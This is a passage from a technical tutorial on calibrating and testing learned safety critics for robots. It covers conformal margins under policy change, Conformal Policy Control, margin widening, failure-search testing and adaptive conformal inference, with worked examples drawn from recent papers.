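The margin is then the smallest q for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,e_i\le q}w_i}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\text{next}}}\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

where eᵢ is the critic's error in case i, α is the error level and w_next is the weight of the case that the critic is about to judge. If all weights are 1, this gives the ordinary conformal margin.

Suppose the USB arm's old policy pushed gently 90% of the time and fast 10%, while the new one pushes gently 45% of the time and fast 55%. Of 100 calibration cases, 90 are gentle pushes with a weight of 0.5 and 10 are fast pushes with a weight of 5.5. The gentle pushes had errors of at most 0.10, and the fast ones had errors from 0.11 to 0.20 in steps of 0.01. At an error level of 10%, the ordinary margin is the 91st smallest error, 0.11. Nine of the ten fast pushes had larger errors, so this margin would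 fail about half the time under the new policy. The weighted margin is 0.19 for a gentle push and 0.20 for a fast one.

After reweighting, the ten fast pushes carry 55% of the total weight, so the result depends mostly on them. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{90\times 0.5^2+10\times 5.5^2}\approx 31$$

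The 100 old cases are about as informative as 31 fresh ones from the new policy. They are too few to judge a fast push at an error level of 5%. Together they make up only 100/105.5, or 94.8%, of the total weight, so no finite margin reaches 95% and the filter has to reject the push.

These weights correct only for the choice of action in a given state. If the new policy also reaches different states, each calibration case has to be a whole run, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all its actions. Suppose the arm makes 120 independent choices per run. If the share of fast pushes rises from 10% to 12%, 100 old runs are worth about 59 new ones. If it rises to 20%, the engineer would need about 310,000 old runs to match one new run.

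### Actions that the old policy never took

If the old policy never took an action, the ratio for that action has a zero in its denominator, and reweighting can't supply the missing evidence. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose the old policy always pushed the connector, and the new policy pushes it the same way half the time and twists it the other half. All 100 recorded pushes then have a weight of 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5 because the record covers only half of what the new policy does.

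A new filter can cause the same problem. If its fallback policy retreats in a way that the calibration policy never did, the record contains no such cases to reweight. The engineer then has to collect new cases, prevent the new actions or find another way to limit the error.

### Conformal Policy Control

Reweighting can show that a new policy is too risky, but the engineer still has to decide what to use instead. If the engineer estimates the danger of many candidate policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe, the minimisation bias affects that choice too. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, avoids this by making the choice part of the calibration.

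Their method starts with a safe reference policy, whose average harm is within the user's tolerance α, and a new policy that someone has optimised for reward. It limits how far the robot may depart from the safe policy:

$$\pi_\beta(a|s)\;\propto\;\min\left\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a|s)\right\}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy. An action that the safe policy never takes has zero probability at every β.

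To choose β, the method starts with the most cautious value and works upwards. At each value, it reweights the safe policy's recorded cases and checks whether

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\;\le\;\alpha$$

where ℓᵢ is the harm in case i, B is the greatest possible harm and w_max is the largest weight that the next case could have. The extra term treats the next case as if it will cause the greatest possible harm. The search stops before the first value that fails the check. Working upwards matters because the estimated harm may rise and fall as β grows. A search from the bold end could stop at a value that passes only by luck.

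Suppose the old policy is the safe one of the two in the USB example, and its record has 1,000 pushes. Of the 900 gentle pushes, 18 did damage, and of the 100 fast ones, 20 did. The tolerance is 0.10.

| Limit β | Share of fast pushes | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safe policy) | 10% | 0.039 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.054 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.078 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.096 |
| 4 | 47% | 0.109 |
| 5.5 (new policy) | 55% | 0.124 |

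If the search tries only these values, it selects β = 3. The robot can then draw pushes from the new policy until it accepts one, always accepting a gentle push and accepting a fast one 55% of the time. The accepted pushes are fast 40% of the time, and neither policy has to be retrained.

The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.118. The proof assumes that the safe policy really meets the tolerance and passes the check on the calibration data, that harm has a known maximum, and that each policy gives some probability to every action the others might take. The situations the agent faces must also keep coming from the same distribution. Like other conformal guarantees, this one limits average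 harm and not the harm in any particular situation.

The proof also requires exact weights, which are impractical to compute after several policy updates because they then depend on every possible ordering of the data. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture and estimating w_max from samples, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the method they ran.

The assumption about situations is a serious problem for a robot, because each action changes the next state. An engineer could treat a whole run as one action, but the ratios would then multiply over the run, and the effective sample size could become very small.

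### Results on questions, data selection and sequences

Prinster and colleagues tested a related method on medical question answering, without a change of policy. The method sets a confidence threshold and removes claims that fall below it from a language model's answers, to limit the share of remaining claims that are false. This share can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if an answer has one false claim among four and the threshold removes a true one, the share rises from a quarter to a third. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a stricter setting never increases harm, so its guarantee doesn't apply here. The new method kept the share of false claims at or below the target over 25 random splits of the data. It also retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

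The active-learning test did use policy control. A model chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aerofoils and healthcare use. Its policy favoured examples with uncertain predictions, which often lay in regions of the data that Prinster and colleagues had marked as off limits. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases ending up lower than without the limit.

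The molecule-design test used an artificial benchmark that imitates the structure of molecule design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which broke the benchmark's rules. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. Policy control kept that share near the chosen tolerance. When the tolerance was above 60%, the search also found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer trials on invalid ones.

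The active-learning and sequence tests are good evidence that the method can control the rate of unwanted choices as a policy changes. But a tolerance above 60% is useful only where a violation does no more than waste a trial. The tests didn't use a robot or cover very rare harm.

### Widening the margin for each update

An engineer can also keep the ordinary weights and widen the margin by the most that a policy update could increase the error. This is an application of *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which guards against the worst change within a given limit. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply it to a car that plans a path past a pedestrian, who reacts to the car. The error in each run is the greatest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. If q is the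 conformal margin from runs with the old policy, the new margin r must satisfy

$$r\;\ge\;q+K\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

The last factor is the largest change in any of the car's commands, and K is the furthest a one-unit change could move the pedestrian. The justification compares the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meeting the old car and the new one. If the prediction was wrong by at most q with the old car, it is wrong by at most q plus the pedestrian's extra movement with the new one.

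K comes from following the two cars step by step. In each step, the gap between their positions is at most a times the previous gap plus b times the change in command. The gap between the two pedestrians' positions is at most c times its previous value plus d times the gap between the cars. (The paper also allows the pedestrian to react directly to the command, which this version leaves out.) Over T steps, this gives

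$$K=d\left(b\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}a^t\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c^t$$

If a or c is above 1, K grows exponentially with T. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, with a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 1.05 and d = 0.05, and that the new policy changes the car's speed by at most 0.1 metres per second.

| Length of run | Largest gap between the cars | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.1 m | 0.06 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.2 m | 0.33 m |
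| 5 seconds | 0.5 m | 5.2 m |
| 10 seconds | 1 m | 130 m |

The ten-second margin would keep the car off the road altogether. It is this large because the bound assumes that every reaction amplifies the previous difference as much as possible. Real pedestrians rarely behave like that, and nobody would walk an extra 130 metres because a car is one metre further along. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far too cautious for even moderately long runs. They suggest estimating the sensitivity from test runs with different margins instead. The estimate is more useful but weakens the guarantee, since the tests may miss the situation in which people react most strongly.

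### Solving for the new margin

The formula is still circular, because the new policy depends on the new margin. One solution is to try increasing margins, plan a path for each and stop at the first that satisfies the inequality. A quicker one uses a limit κ on how much the error can change for each unit of change in the margin. The requirement becomes r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|, and if κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

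$$r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q+\kappa\,r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q\le r_{\text{old}}\\[2ex]\dfrac{q-\kappa\,r_{\text{old}}}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q>r_{\text{old}}\end{cases}$$

In the paper's simulation with six small drones, the starting margin was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first calibration gave 1.31 metres. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the margin had fallen to about 1 metre.

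A loose bound is a bigger problem when the margin has to grow. If the old margin is 1 metre and the new calibration gives 1.5, the formula gives a new margin of 2.25 metres with κ = 0.6 and 6 metres with κ = 0.9. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins settle close to a stable value if κ is below one third. The drones' margins also settled with κ = 0.6, which the proof doesn't cover. But the paper doesn't derive 0.6 from the drones' dynamics, and the coverage guarantee holds only if κ is high enough.

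### How the wider margins performed

In the car simulation, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictions didn't account for this. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times before updating it and aimed for a margin that would cover 90% of runs. With the extra allowance, the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres and kept its coverage throughout. When they recalibrated after each update but left out the allowance, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. This was probably because the first car was very cautious and stayed so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted. The prediction errors were therefore small and produced a small margin, so the next car drove closer and the pedestrian reacted more strongly. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54 metres, which covered almost no runs.

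The controllers in the later paper learn to allow for errors in a model of the robot's motion. In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze of 17 round obstacles, again with a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Final margin | Runs covered | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
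| Recalibrated with allowance | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

The allowance restored the coverage but prevented no more collisions than the simpler methods did. The result was similar for the drones, which had no collisions under any method, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid them. These experiments show that a policy update can break a statistical guarantee, but they provide little evidence about how often this leads to an accident. Coverage of 99.8% against a target of 90% also suggests that the allowance was larger than necessary.

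*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots, where a wider margin for one robot can change the errors of all the others. The extended method calculates one error per mission for each type of robot, so robots on the same mission can influence each other without violating the statistical assumptions. Each type needs its own sensitivity bound.

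None of these papers calibrates a safety critic. To apply the method to one, an engineer would also need to bound how quickly the critic's error can change from one state to the next. A network's error can jump at the edge of a hazard, so this bound may be very large in the states that matter most.

### Action probabilities or sensitivity

The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on what the engineer knows.

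| | Reweighting | Widening the margin |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must know | How likely each policy is to take each action | How strongly the robot and its surroundings react to a changed command |
| Large policy change | A few cases carry most of the weight | The margin may become too wide to use |
| Actions the old policy never took | No valid margin | Covered if the sensitivity bound holds for them |
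| Long runs | Ratios multiply | The bound can grow exponentially |

Action probabilities are often easy to obtain, because many learned policies calculate them before each choice. The engineer should log them at the time, including any effect of the filter, since they are harder to reconstruct later. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) shows how knowing the probabilities strengthens the guarantee in a simpler setting, where a rule decides once per person whether to give a treatment. If the data come from an experiment with known assignment probabilities, the paper's limit on harm holds for any sample size. If the probabilities have to be estimated, the guarantee is only approximate and improves as the data grow. Reweighting doesn't suit a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because changing that action makes the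 ratio zero or undefined.

Widening the margin works for such policies, but the sensitivity of the surroundings is usually harder to determine. A bound is realistic for a drone in open air, because a small change in thrust causes a small change in position. For the USB arm, one millimetre can decide whether the connector slides into the slot or hits the motherboard, so any valid bound would be very large. If the arm's policy chooses at random among a few kinds of push, reweighting is the better option for small updates. After a large update, neither approach is likely to give a usable margin, so the engineer will need fresh calibration runs under the new policy with the filter switched on.

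## Testing a critic before relying on it

A filter changes which states the robot reaches, so good results on held-out recordings don't show how it will perform on the robot. Testers should therefore run the complete system first and then look for the cause of each failure.

1. Freeze the task policy, critic, threshold and fallback policy, and run them together from normal starting conditions. Count accidents, interventions and completed tasks.
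2. Save states and proposed actions from these runs, including rejected actions. Simulate what would have followed each action and compare the outcomes with the critic's decisions.
3. Score the cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe separately.
4. Repeat all of this with changed surroundings, changed dynamics and a changed task policy, one change at a time.

### Finding out what would have happened

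Complete runs can't show whether an alarm was justified, because the robot never carries out the rejected action. A simulator can return to the same state and try that action. Mootz and colleagues simulate the proposed action and then let the fallback policy take over. If the fallback policy can't keep the robot safe from there, they count the action as a hazard.

This suits a critic that predicts whether the robot can still escape. If the critic predicts the task policy's future cost, the task policy has to continue the simulation instead. If outcomes are random, each action has to be simulated repeatedly. For example, 100 simulations of an action with a true danger of 0.20 give an estimate with a standard error of 0.04.

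*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) tests safety value functions in simulation. About half of the starting states come from the set that the function classifies as safe, and half from outside it. The *effective safe volume* is the share of all states that the function classifies as safe, multiplied by the fraction of those that stay safe in simulation.

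The functions below were trained using the equations of motion, either alone or with examples of attempted escapes. The attempts used either commands sampled from the whole permitted range or only the most extreme commands. A cart-pole is a cart that balances a pole.

| System and training | "Safe" states that failed | "Unsafe" states that stayed safe | Effective safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing rocket, equations alone | 76% | 0.1% | 9% |
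| Landing rocket, sampled commands | 56% | 3% | 2% |
| Landing rocket, extreme commands | 1.2% | 6% | 24% |
| Cart-pole, sampled commands | No states classified as safe | 4% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, extreme commands | 0.2% | 3% | 32% |

The near-zero false-alarm rate measured for the rocket's equations-only function is misleading, because the test uses the fallback policy derived from that function. A bad fallback policy fails from most states, which makes the function's warnings look correct. To distinguish correct warnings from a bad fallback policy, Agrawal and colleagues started the policy from 250 states that a grid calculation had shown to be safe. Any failure from those states is due to the policy.

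Derajić warns that such simulations miss failures after the time limit and don't test the deployed filter, which may choose different actions. They can therefore only supplement the complete runs.

### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a car needs 0.6 metres to stop, but its critic rates every distance above 0.5 metres as safe. In tests spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres, the critic is wrong only 1% of the time. Between 0.5 and 0.7 metres, it is wrong half the time. The second figure matters more, because a filter often lets the car continue until it is close to the boundary.

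When outcomes are random, testers need to define the boundary between success and failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test method for robots that grasp objects, places it where the expected success rate is 50% and concentrates further tests there.

If many false alarms occur near the boundary, the critic's input may be the cause. Mootz and colleagues check this by grouping similar encoded states and actions into cells. Suppose 300 of 1,000 harmless actions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of harmless actions to catch every recorded hazard. A classifier that uses the exact encoded state can do better, unless the encoder gives harmless and hazardous cases identical codes.

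### Which figure reveals which failure

| Figure | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: share of unsafe runs with an alarm | Missed hazards | It is perfect if the critic rejects everything |
| False-alarm rate: share of safe runs with an alarm | Over-caution | It is perfect if the critic rejects nothing |
| Calibration error | Scores that don't match how often harm occurs | It can be zero for a useless critic |
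| Warning time | Alarms that come too late | The average leaves out failures without an alarm |
| Completed tasks | Robots that stall | It ignores harm done along the way |

If 1% of actions are harmful and a critic scores every action at 0.01, its calibration error is zero, yet it can't distinguish harmful actions from safe ones. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), is 0.0099, which also looks excellent. A discounted score isn't a probability, so the engineer has to compare it with the discounted outcome instead.

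A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the fallback policy to work. An alarm 0.3 seconds before impact doesn't help if the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses the share of missed hazards as its main safety measure. It also counts rejected actions and stuck robots, because otherwise "a safe-but-frozen system would appear optimal". It compares critics at the same detection rate, so that none looks better just because its threshold is stricter or looser.

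GS, Ravi and colleagues (*CORE-RL*, 2026) count a run as failed if it breaks the safety limit or doesn't complete the task. They tested trained policies without run-time filters, in 10,000 simulated runs per setting, and required a failure rate below 5% with high confidence. One car policy broke the safety limit in 3.0% of runs and failed the task in 1.6%. It would have passed either test alone, but its combined failure rate of 4.6% had an upper confidence limit of 5.1%, so it failed. A policy for a four-legged robot completed its task in 98.5% of runs but broke the safety limit in 99.8%.

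### Why a critic can't judge itself

Training selects actions for which the critic predicts a low cost, so a low predicted cost is not evidence of safety. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The unsafe event is missing from the cost model's training data, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy chooses the unsafe action and appears to meet a cost limit of zero.

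Measuring the real cost reveals the violation but doesn't correct the policy. Each violation raises the penalty weight λ, but λ times a predicted cost of 0 is still 0, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action.

The same problem arises if the world model that trained the critic also generates the tests. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value of such a test depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system and covers the conditions the system will meet. Force sensors, recorded collisions or a separate simulator would provide more independent outcomes.

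### Why most alarms can be false

In the changed USB scene, Shithil and Liu's critic detected 57% of unsafe runs and cleared 91% of safe ones. How often its alarms are right depends on how common unsafe runs are. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 runs.

| | 1% unsafe | 10% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs with an alarm | 57 | 570 | 2,850 |
| Safe runs with an alarm | 891 | 810 | 450 |
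| Share of alarms that are right | 6% | 41% | 86% |
| Unsafe runs without an alarm | 43 | 430 | 2,150 |

If accidents are rare in practice, a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs makes a critic's alarms look far more reliable than they will be. For half the alarms to be right when 1% of runs are unsafe, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9% to about 0.6%.

An alarm that is right 6% of the time can still be worth acting on. In the earlier example, where a repair takes 600 minutes and an interruption takes 3, stopping at each alarm saves 36 minutes of repairs on average, provided that stopping is safe. But a person who has to check each alarm may soon start ignoring them.

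Some common summary measures depend on the share of unsafe cases in the test set. *AUROC* doesn't, because it is the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. *Average precision* summarises the fraction of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, so it usually falls when unsafe cases become rarer. An engineer who reports average precision should also report the share of unsafe cases.

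### How many runs are enough

If n independent runs produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If no run fails, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50. The limit falls to about 1% after 300 runs, and supporting a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. For the USB arm, at 12 seconds per run, 300 runs take an hour and 30,000 take 100 hours, not counting resets.

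One failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% limit from 300 to about 470, and two failures raise it to about 630. The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a method that allows for repeated checks, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would make the limit invalid.

The runs also have to be independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose an engineer does 300 runs in 30 sessions, and a badly mounted camera would make every run in a session fail. The 300 runs then count as only 30 independent runs, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

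Each changed condition needs its own runs. To show with 95% confidence overall that the failure rate is below 1% in each of nine conditions, an engineer needs about 520 runs without a failure in each. This number comes from the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted chance of error among the tests. GS and colleagues use the correction for their noise settings.

How precisely a test measures a critic's detection rate depends on the number of unsafe runs, not the total number of runs. With 50 unsafe runs, a measured rate of 57% has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. Comparing two systems takes even more runs. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each system.

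### Pushes, rough ground and noisy actions

Each type of change can expose a different weakness. One of GS and colleagues' navigation policies failed in 2.9% of runs under normal conditions and 3.0% with noise added to its actions. When they also added noise to its sensor readings, it failed in 68% of runs.

Ju and colleagues compared two versions of their receding-horizon critic on a simulated four-legged robot. One uses a *nominal dynamics model*, the simulator's standard equations of motion, to predict the next state and then scores that state. The other takes the action as an input and learns its effect from recorded steps, which include randomised physical properties.

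Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven ground with one of two disturbances. One was a push, at twice the usual strength, that suddenly changed the robot's speed and joint positions. The other was action noise, with a standard deviation of half the action range, to imitate a poor task policy. They varied how often each disturbance occurred and averaged the results over five training runs.

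The critic with the action input led to more successful runs under pushes and on uneven ground, where the robot's motion differed from the nominal model's predictions. It also did slightly better with occasional action noise, but the critic with the nominal model did better with frequent noise. Ju and colleagues think this is because large, frequent action errors directly disturb a critic that takes the action as input. An engineer who tested only with frequent action noise would have chosen the version that copes worse with pushes.

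One run on uneven ground shows how the nominal dynamics model causes false alarms. Around steps 175 to 190, the model predicted a next state with a safety score of about 0.5, while the state the robot actually reached scored close to 1, so the filter corrected the robot's actions unnecessarily. But both scores come from the same critic, so the comparison shows the model's error without proving that the robot was safe.

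Ju and colleagues also compared the critic with the action input to SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, under pushes. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds.

| | Flat ground: Ju and colleagues | Flat ground: SafeFall | Uneven ground: Ju and colleagues | Uneven ground: SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe runs predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
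| Average warning | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

Uneven ground more than doubled the critic's missed hazards and slightly reduced its false alarms. The paper uses "false positives" for unsafe runs that were predicted to be safe, the reverse of the usual meaning in failure detection. The error rates cover only the last five steps of each run, so an alarm a tenth of a second before a fall can count as a success. The paper reports accuracies of 55% to 62%, but these error rates imply more than 70%. The ranking of the two predictors is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

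Longer warnings aren't always better. Among look-aheads of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, 25 gave the best balance of success and reward, and 50 made the robot too cautious. The average warning of 30 steps is longer than the 25-step look-ahead, so some early alarms may reflect over-caution. All these tests took place in simulation, and a real robot would need its own tests.

### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, an engineer can look for them deliberately. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never crashed.

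They then tried two search methods. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning agent chooses the noise and gets a higher reward when it causes a collision using noise that is likely to occur. With this method, the truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly generates noise patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30% and trains a generator on them. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, or 3%.

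Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. The 2,000 random runs support a rate below about 0.15% under that noise model, but the searches show that collisions are possible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains that a counterexample proves a system can fail but doesn't show whether its failure rate exceeds a set limit.

A high hit rate can also come from finding the same failure repeatedly. Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing was prone to this, while the diffusion method found more varied and more likely failures. They also checked whether braking could have prevented each of the nine collisions. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough, so they attributed only the other five to its planning software. Testers can use the same check to tell whether a safety critic warned too late or the system responded badly to a timely warning.

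To turn a targeted search into a failure rate, the engineer has to know how much more often it tests each situation than normal use would. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance weights for a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Random testing would need about 280,000 runs to find 100 failures. For tests that differ only in their starting state, the weighted estimate is

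$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,f_i$$

where p(sᵢ) is the probability of starting state sᵢ in normal use, q(sᵢ) is its probability in the test, and fᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose awkward starting poses make up 1% of normal use but half of 200 test runs. Ten of the 100 awkward starts fail, and none of the ordinary ones do. The raw failure rate is 5%, but each awkward start has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate in normal use is 10 × 0.02/200 = 0.1%. Testing more awkward starts makes their failure rate easier to measure, but the overall estimate is still uncertain because 100 ordinary starts without a failure only support a failure rate below about 3% for such starts.

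Failures found in simulation may not occur on the real robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a few results from the target system to correct the simulator's predictions and choose the next tests. In driving, manipulation and walking tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. An engineer can add such failures to the critic's training data, but then needs new cases to test the retrained critic.

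## Correcting the critic's threshold during operation

A threshold that passed every test can become wrong during a run, for example when a robot moves from a dry floor onto a wet one. Nobody can collect a new calibration set at that moment, but the robot can compare each prediction with what it observes next and widen its safety margin when the predictions get worse.

### How the margin adapts

The usual method is *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI). Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for data whose distribution changes over time. Like split conformal prediction, it takes the margin from a sorted list of past errors. But it can add each new error to the list, and it changes the error level after every step:

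$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target, αₜ is the working error level and λ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working level by 0.04, which widens the margin. Each success raises the level by 0.01, so the margin may narrow. Four successes cancel one miss, so the level stays steady when a fifth of the steps are misses.

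Suppose a robot's list contains 100 position errors, one for each whole number of millimetres from 1 to 100. The robot then drives onto a wet floor, where every error is 95 millimetres.

| Step on the wet floor | Working level | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 81 mm | Miss |
| 2 | 0.16 | 86 mm | Miss |
| 3 | 0.12 | 91 mm | Miss |
| 4 | 0.08 | 95 mm | Covered |

If the new errors were 150 millimetres, larger than any on the list, there would be four misses. At ten steps a second, the margin is therefore too small for 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, which may be long enough to hit something.

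### What a long-run average permits

The guarantee for ACI needs no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. After T steps,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

With the settings above, the right-hand side is 17/T, so the share of misses is within 0.17 of the target after 100 steps and within 0.017 after 1,000. A 120-step run of the USB arm could include up to 41 misses without violating the guarantee.

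The guarantee doesn't limit when the misses occur. They could all come at the start of a run, or whenever the robot is close to an obstacle. Gibbs and Candès consider the bound nearly tight for the worst case just after the method starts. ACI also adjusts the margin toward the target miss rate, not toward zero misses, so a long series of accurate predictions narrows the margin until misses return.

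A larger step size reacts faster but makes the margin fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and a target miss rate of 0.1 to predict stock price volatility. They showed four stocks on which a fixed error level clearly failed. ACI kept the miss rate over two-year periods within the range expected by chance, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But with that step size, ACI guarantees only that the average miss rate over the first 1,000 steps is within 0.18 of the target. A forecaster can accept a bad month if the error rate is right over several years, but this long-run average is less useful for a robot that may not survive its first serious error.

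Later variants update the working level differently, though the engineer still has to choose a step size. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes two. One divides each step by the accumulated size of past updates, and the other combines several learners that started at different times, so the newest ones use no old data.

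### ACoFi compares the critic with itself

To use ACI with a safety value function, an engineer has to measure the function's errors while the robot works. The true safety value depends on the best possible future, which the robot never observes. ACoFi, which Huriot and colleagues published in April 2026, uses a substitute. One step after each action, it calculates the critic's training target from the new observation and measures how far the original prediction was above it:

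$$S_t=\max\left\{0,\;Q(s_t,a_t)-\Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,l(s_t)+\gamma\min\{l(s_t),V(s_{t+1})\}\Bigr]\right\}$$

Suppose γ is 0.98, the present margin l is 1.00, and the critic gave the action a value of 0.50. If the next state has a value of 0.33, the updated estimate is 0.34 and the error is 0.16.

ACI computes a margin q from these errors. The task policy's next action passes only if its value is at least q + γε + (1 − γ)l, where ε is the lowest acceptable safety value. With q = 0.16, ε = 0.1 and l still at 1.00, the threshold is 0.28. When the working level is too low for the number of recorded errors, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over. This also happens just after the start, because with a target of 0.2 a finite margin needs at least four recorded errors.

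The long-run guarantee limits how often a task action leads to a state with a critic value below ε. It doesn't limit collisions, and Huriot and colleagues state that ACoFi doesn't certify the fallback policy as safe. They assume that errors in the learned value tend to accompany real changes in safety.

The ACoFi experiments used CarGoal, in which a simulated car steers by camera to a series of goals among obstacles. Each method had 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

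| Method | Unsafe steps per run | Steps under the fallback policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, target 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, target 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACoFi's strictest setting had one-seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold. With a target of 0.4, ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold and reached slightly more goals. Filtering itself caused most of the lost performance, since even the fixed threshold cut the number of goals reached by 80%.

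The table counts a step as unsafe when the learned critic rates it unsafe, not when the car actually collides. ACoFi uses the same critic to decide when to intervene, so if the critic failed to detect an obstacle, driving into it would neither trigger the filter nor count as an unsafe step. The result therefore shows that ACoFi keeps the car in states its critic rates highly, but not how many crashes it prevents.

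In a simpler car task, Huriot and colleagues randomly varied speed and steering, and every run reached its goals. With both disturbances at once, the number of unsafe steps in a run of about 600 fell only from 3.4 with the fixed threshold to 2.4 with ACoFi, again as counted by the critic.

### When the critic is consistent and wrong

Cao and Bansal (September 2026) showed how ACoFi's error measure can fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car at its normal speed, then trained a safety value function on imagined runs in that model. In the test, a slippery area of the road made the car 1.5 times faster.

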